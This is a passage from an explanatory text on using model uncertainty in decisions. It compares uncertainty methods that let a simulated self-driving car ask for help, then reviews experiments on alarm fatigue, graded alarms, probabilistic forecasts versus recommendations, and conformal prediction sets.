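where a larger β makes the car more cautious. If the average is five seconds, the standard deviation is two and β is 2, the result is one second and the car asks for help. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the result is four seconds and the car continues. A third approach, a pure novelty detector, requested help whenever an image looked sufficiently unlike the training images, whether or not a crash seemed likely.

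The researchers adjusted each method so that the car drove itself for the same share of the time. They assumed that a person who was asked for help would always prevent the crash. The table shows the percentage of crashes prevented.

| Method | Driving itself 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty detector | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
| Deterministic network | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 |
| Bayesian network with dropout | 82.0 | 74.9 | 56.8 |
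| Bayesian network with a distribution for each weight | 83.2 | 76.5 | 56.3 |
| Ensemble | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 |

All three methods that used the spread did better than the deterministic network when the car could get help only 10% of the time, but only the ensemble did better when it could get help half the time. The spread seems to have been most useful when help was scarce, because the timing of each request mattered more. But the results don't separate the benefit of the spread from that of averaging the predictions, since the Bayesian methods used both.

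The novelty detector did worse than asking for help at random. A car that asked at random 10% of the time should avert about 10% of crashes, but the detector averted 7.6%. With help half the time, it averted 23.6% instead of about 50%. This may be because a plain wall seen from close up is a simple image that doesn't look unusual, even though the car is about to hit it. At 90% autonomy, combining the detector with the deterministic network also averted only 7.6% of crashes, compared with 50.7% for the network alone.

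McAllister and colleagues found a better use for a model of familiar images. For each new image, their method uses the model to create several similar images that look like the training data, then averages the network's predictions for them. A different floor colour should then have little effect, while an ambiguous object should produce varied predictions and make the car more cautious. The method averages over possible inputs, as the correction for noisy readings does, and can also average over models.

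With help available half the time, the method raised the share of crashes averted by 1.8 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the network. At 90% autonomy, it made almost no difference for most networks and lowered the ensemble's result from 65.2% to 64.0%.

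## How people act on uncertain alarms

The calculations so far assume that people act correctly on the system's output. In practice, a nurse may ignore an alarm, and a road manager may decide that a 20% chance of frost is too small to matter. Experiments suggest that such errors are common and depend partly on how the system presents its output.

### Alarm fatigue and the cry-wolf effect

People who hear many false alarms tend to respond more slowly to later alarms, or not at all. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue, and psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect.

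Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied how people respond to alarms of different precision. In their experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm system checked about six containers a minute. The students had five seconds to decide whether to rework each container, while also doing mental arithmetic, and could not check whether an alarm was true. The researchers divided them into five groups, each with a different alarm precision, and told them how reliable their system was. A correct decision earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2. Students received €7, plus up to €8 for good scores.

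In the second half of the experiment, students responded to about 16% of alarms on average when the precision was 0.1, and to almost all when it was 0.7 or 0.9. But individual students differed widely. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a precision of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of them, 16 responded to some, and 3 responded to nearly all.

Ignoring the alarms was often sensible. A miss and a false alarm were equally bad, so students should have responded only to alarms with a precision above 0.5. A student who ignored every alarm with a precision of 0.3 would be correct 70% of the time. Responding to a random 30% of those alarms, a habit called probability matching, would be correct only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Ignoring such alarms would be dangerous on a ward where a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, because staff there should respond even to alarms with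 a precision of 0.1. The experiment can't show whether they would, because its payoffs made a miss no worse than a false alarm.

The intensive-care alarms that Drew and colleagues recorded had a precision of 11.2%, close to the lowest in this experiment. But nurses can usually check an alarm by looking at the patient. In three further experiments with 200 people, Manzey and colleagues let participants check alarms against other information, which greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect. The benefit remained when checking took more effort, but it depended on how much other work the participants had.

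Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, report that false alarms make people less likely to act on an alarm, while misses make them less willing to rely on silence. The two effects are not fully separate. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer found that when the risk was high, people whose system was prone to false alarms checked more often after both silence and alarms.

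### Graded alarms

A graded alarm has several levels, such as a yellow warning and a red alarm, to show roughly how likely the hazard is. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared two graded alarms with a binary one, using the same simulated plant and 44 students. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty. Each system flagged 68 of the 100, and 43% of those flagged were faulty. Students lost 2 points for each wrong decision and earned 1.5 for each correct answer in a second task, with each point worth two euro cents.

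| System | Signal | Precision | Average responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | red | 0.43 | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | red | 0.88 | 16 of 16 |
| | yellow | 0.29 | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | red | 0.88 | 16 of 16 |
| | amber | 0.50 | 12 of 18 |
| | yellow | 0.18 | 1 of 34 |

When students could not tell true signals from false ones at the same alarm level, they made about 22 needless responses with the yes/no alarm, 10 with the two-level alarm and 9 with the three-level alarm. The graded alarms significantly reduced needless responses but not misses, and they made no difference to the second task.

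The payoffs may explain why misses did not fall. A miss was penalized no more than a needless response, so students had good reason to ignore a yellow signal with a precision of 0.29. If a miss had been penalized ten times as heavily, they should have responded to every yellow signal in both graded systems.

Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that students with the three-level alarm treated yellow almost like silence, so they may have been using the system as a yes/no alarm with a stricter threshold. The same laboratory later tested this idea with 60 students by adding a yes/no alarm that sounded only for cases that would have been amber or red. Its precision was 0.69, and students followed nearly all its alarms. They missed fewer faults with it than with any other system, even though it stayed silent for more of the faults.

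People can catch more faulty containers with a stricter alarm, even though it flags fewer of them. The stricter alarm would flag about 34 containers, including 23 or 24 of the 30 faulty ones, and someone who followed every alarm would catch all of those 23 or 24. The original yes/no alarm flagged 68 containers, including about 29 faulty ones, but a student who responded to 38 of the 68 alarms at random would catch only about 16.

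### Choosing a threshold for people who ignore alarms

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) changed the cost–loss model so that the share of people who obey a warning depends on how often warnings are false. The best warning threshold then depends on how people respond as well as on their costs.

In a hypothetical ward, 900 patients have a risk of 0.15 and 100 have a risk of 0.80. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a needless response, the threshold is 0.10, so the alarm should sound for everyone. Suppose that staff match probabilities, responding to a random share of alarms equal to the precision.

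| Alarm sounds for | Cost if staff always respond | Cost if staff match probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| all 1,000 patients | 785 | 1,688 |
| the 100 at high risk | 1,235 | 1,375 |
| all, with a different signal for each group | 785 | 1,308 |

The stricter alarm is worse for staff who always respond but better for staff who match their response rate to the probability that an alarm is true. These staff do even better with the graded alarm, though still far worse than if they responded to it every time.

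LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether a stricter threshold helps in practice. Several hundred students played a road manager on 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost a virtual $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the threshold that minimized expected cost was a 0.20 probability of freezing. Students could win a few real dollars for a good final balance. All but a control group received advice on whether to salt, and some of them also saw the probability of freezing. The table shows the average expected cost of a night's decision.

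| Advice to salt when probability is at least | Advice to salt that proved false | Advice only | Advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 0.20 | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 0.30 | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 0.40 | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

The control group, which saw only a temperature forecast, also averaged $1,084. Students would have averaged $920 if they had always followed the advice based on the correct threshold, but few did. Raising that threshold to 0.30 made no significant difference, but adding the probability saved $59 a night.

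This was a weak test of stricter alarms, because raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.30 only reduced the share of advice that was false from 64% to 60%. In the chemical-plant experiment, the stricter alarm reduced the share of alarms that were false from 57% to 31%.

### Probabilities and recommendations

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared probabilities with recommendations. In each of 100 rounds, 240 students chose between paying for protection and risking a loss of 100 tokens. Protection cost 25 tokens for half of them and 75 for the rest, so it had the lower expected cost when the probability of a loss was above a threshold of 0.25 or 0.75, respectively. That probability varied from round to round and averaged 0.5. Students saw no forecast, the probability, a recommendation based on the correct threshold, or both the probability and the recommendation. Every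 1,000 tokens were worth $1, and the average student earned $17. The table shows how often they chose the action with the lower expected cost.

| Threshold | Best action | No forecast | Probability | Recommendation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | protect | 70% | 78% | 87% | 83% |
| 0.25 | take the risk | 28% | 94% | 68% | 91% |
| 0.75 | protect | 22% | 88% | 62% | 82% |
| 0.75 | take the risk | 77% | 81% | 86% | 83% |

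Recommendations worked better when they matched what students would have done anyway, but students were more likely to change their choice when they saw a probability. With a threshold of 0.75, students who had no forecast usually took the risk. When protection was the better choice, 62% of students paid for it if they saw a recommendation to do so, compared with 88% if they saw the probability. Showing both gave most of the advantages of each.

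Students also trusted the forecasts less after errors. Among students at the same point in the game, each earlier error reduced the odds of following a forecast that called for a change. The reduction was about 9% for those who saw only recommendations and about 5% for those who saw probabilities. Bolton and Katok counted both misses and false alarms as errors, so these figures don't isolate the cry-wolf effect.

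The rows with a threshold of 0.25 are the most relevant to safety-critical alarms, which usually have low thresholds. When protection was the right choice, students who saw only the probability protected themselves less often than those who saw only the recommendation (78% versus 87%). This could mean people treat a fairly low probability as a reason to do nothing, even when acting has little downside.

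An earlier road-salting experiment had a similar result. Its 284 students played for small cash prizes, and salting was justified when the probability of freezing was at least about 17%. Among students who started with the more accurate forecasts, those who saw the probability made decisions that cost $223 a night more than the best possible ones, compared with $330 for those who saw only a temperature. But when the probability was between 17% and 23%, just high enough to justify salting, students who saw it failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. Seeing the probability also gave no overall advantage to students who started with the less accurate forecasts, perhaps because early errors had destroyed their trust.

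In a second study with 118 participants, Bolton and Katok told some students how they had calculated the recommendations from the probability and the costs, but these students were no more likely to follow them. In another road-salting experiment, neither explaining the threshold nor describing its long-run benefits significantly improved decisions.

Two flood games show how people use probabilities. Neither had a comparison group that received single-value forecasts, so they don't show whether people do better with probabilities. In *Weighing costs and losses* (Werner, Ramos and colleagues, 2017), students and water professionals played shop owners who could do nothing, put up temporary defences or move their stock. Players whose protection cost little relative to the possible loss acted more readily, as they should. Players also acted more readily when the possible loss was large in absolute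 terms, which could reflect risk aversion.

Arnal, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Willingness-to-pay for a probabilistic flood forecast*, gave forecasters and academics the likely range of a river's rise, then let them bid for a second set of forecasts. Each player had 20,000 tokens, protection cost 2,000 and an unprotected flood cost 4,000. Their bids depended on how good they thought their forecasts and decisions were. Protection cost half as much as a flood, so the threshold for protecting at the lowest average cost was a flood probability of 0.5. Players needed only the median of the forecast to apply this threshold, because a median above the flood level meant the probability of a flood was at least 0.5. The rest of the distribution would have been more useful in a game with a lower threshold.

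### What a person can do with a prediction set

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares calibrated probabilities with prediction sets as aids to human decisions. Someone with no information beyond what the model uses can use a calibrated probability to find the action with the lowest expected loss. A prediction set has no equally clear use, because it doesn't show which of its outcomes are more likely.

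In one example, three conditions A, B and C have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a prediction set with 95% coverage contains B and C. If treating for C needlessly has a loss of 2 and failing to treat it has a loss of 3, a doctor should treat for C when its probability exceeds 0.40. Whether the doctor does so depends on how they interpret the set.

| How the doctor uses the set | Probability of C | Decision |
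|---|---|---|
| treats B and C as equally likely | 0.50 | treat |
| gives the set 95% and divides this by the prior odds | 0.32 | do not treat |
| chooses the action with the smallest worst-case cost | not used | treat |

The second doctor also applies the 95% coverage guarantee to this particular set, although it is only an average over all patients. A doctor with good records could instead look up how often C followed this exact set and base the decision on that frequency. If C followed it 10% of the time, not treating would be right.

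Coverage also doesn't depend on how serious an error is, so leaving a deadly condition out of a set counts the same as leaving out a mild one. Adding conditions raises coverage but makes the set less informative, and a set that lists every condition always includes the correct one but doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Hullman and colleagues suggest reversing the usual order by first requiring a set to be useful for the decision, then making its coverage as high as possible.

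When a doctor has information that the model lacks, neither a calibrated probability nor a coverage guarantee accounts for it, so the doctor can do worse by following the model exactly than by relying on their own judgement.

Prediction sets could still help when there are many possibilities and little time. Hullman and colleagues describe an image-labelling experiment with about 1,000 possible labels. Some participants chose a label and then checked whether it was in the set, while others used the set to narrow their search. Clinicians in an interview study described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment risky, and to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

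Hullman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from the model's set. This restriction stops people from rejecting a set that contains the right label, but also from choosing the right label when the set omits it. It should therefore help most when people seldom know better than the model. Narrowing the options is of little use for a yes/no alarm, because there are only two.

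### Showing the probability or only the alarm

In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argue that medical systems should tell doctors how uncertain they are, so that doctors can order more tests or ask a colleague. In their example, two patients have estimated risks of heart disease of 55% and 65%, with standard deviations of 7.6 and 15.3 percentage points across 1,000 retrained models. They would flag the second patient as needing more information. But as with patient C, the larger spread might not justify a delay if the doctor would start treatment at a risk of 10%.

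The strongest reason to show a probability is that users differ in how much each kind of error harms them or in what else they know. No single frost warning can suit both a raisin grower and a road authority. A nurse can also combine a probability with what she sees at the bedside. Suppose the monitor gives a sepsis risk of 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9, and the nurse notices a sign that is four times as common in patients with sepsis as in others. The odds become 4 to 9, a risk of 0.31. She can't make this calculation from a label alone. The calculation is wrong if the monitor has already used the same sign, because it then counts that evidence twice.

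Giving people an alarm without the probability makes more sense when the consequences of a mistake are the same for everyone, the right action is clear and there are only seconds to act. A driver about to hit an obstacle has no time to decide whether a probability is high enough to act on. The alarm threshold still has to account for how people respond, because a theoretically correct one can fail if they ignore most of the warnings.

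Practice may help people use either format. Students increasingly chose the better action over the 100 rounds of Bolton and Katok's game. But they saw the outcome after every decision, whereas a nurse may never learn whether a patient would have deteriorated without treatment. Training on past cases with known outcomes could provide that feedback, but would probably need to include many low-probability cases where acting is still the right choice.

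An alarm set at the right threshold can also show the probability when people have time to read it. In a road-salting experiment with 170 students, those who saw advice and a probability made better decisions on average than those who saw only the temperature. But when the probability was only just high enough to justify salting, both groups were about equally likely to leave the roads unsalted.
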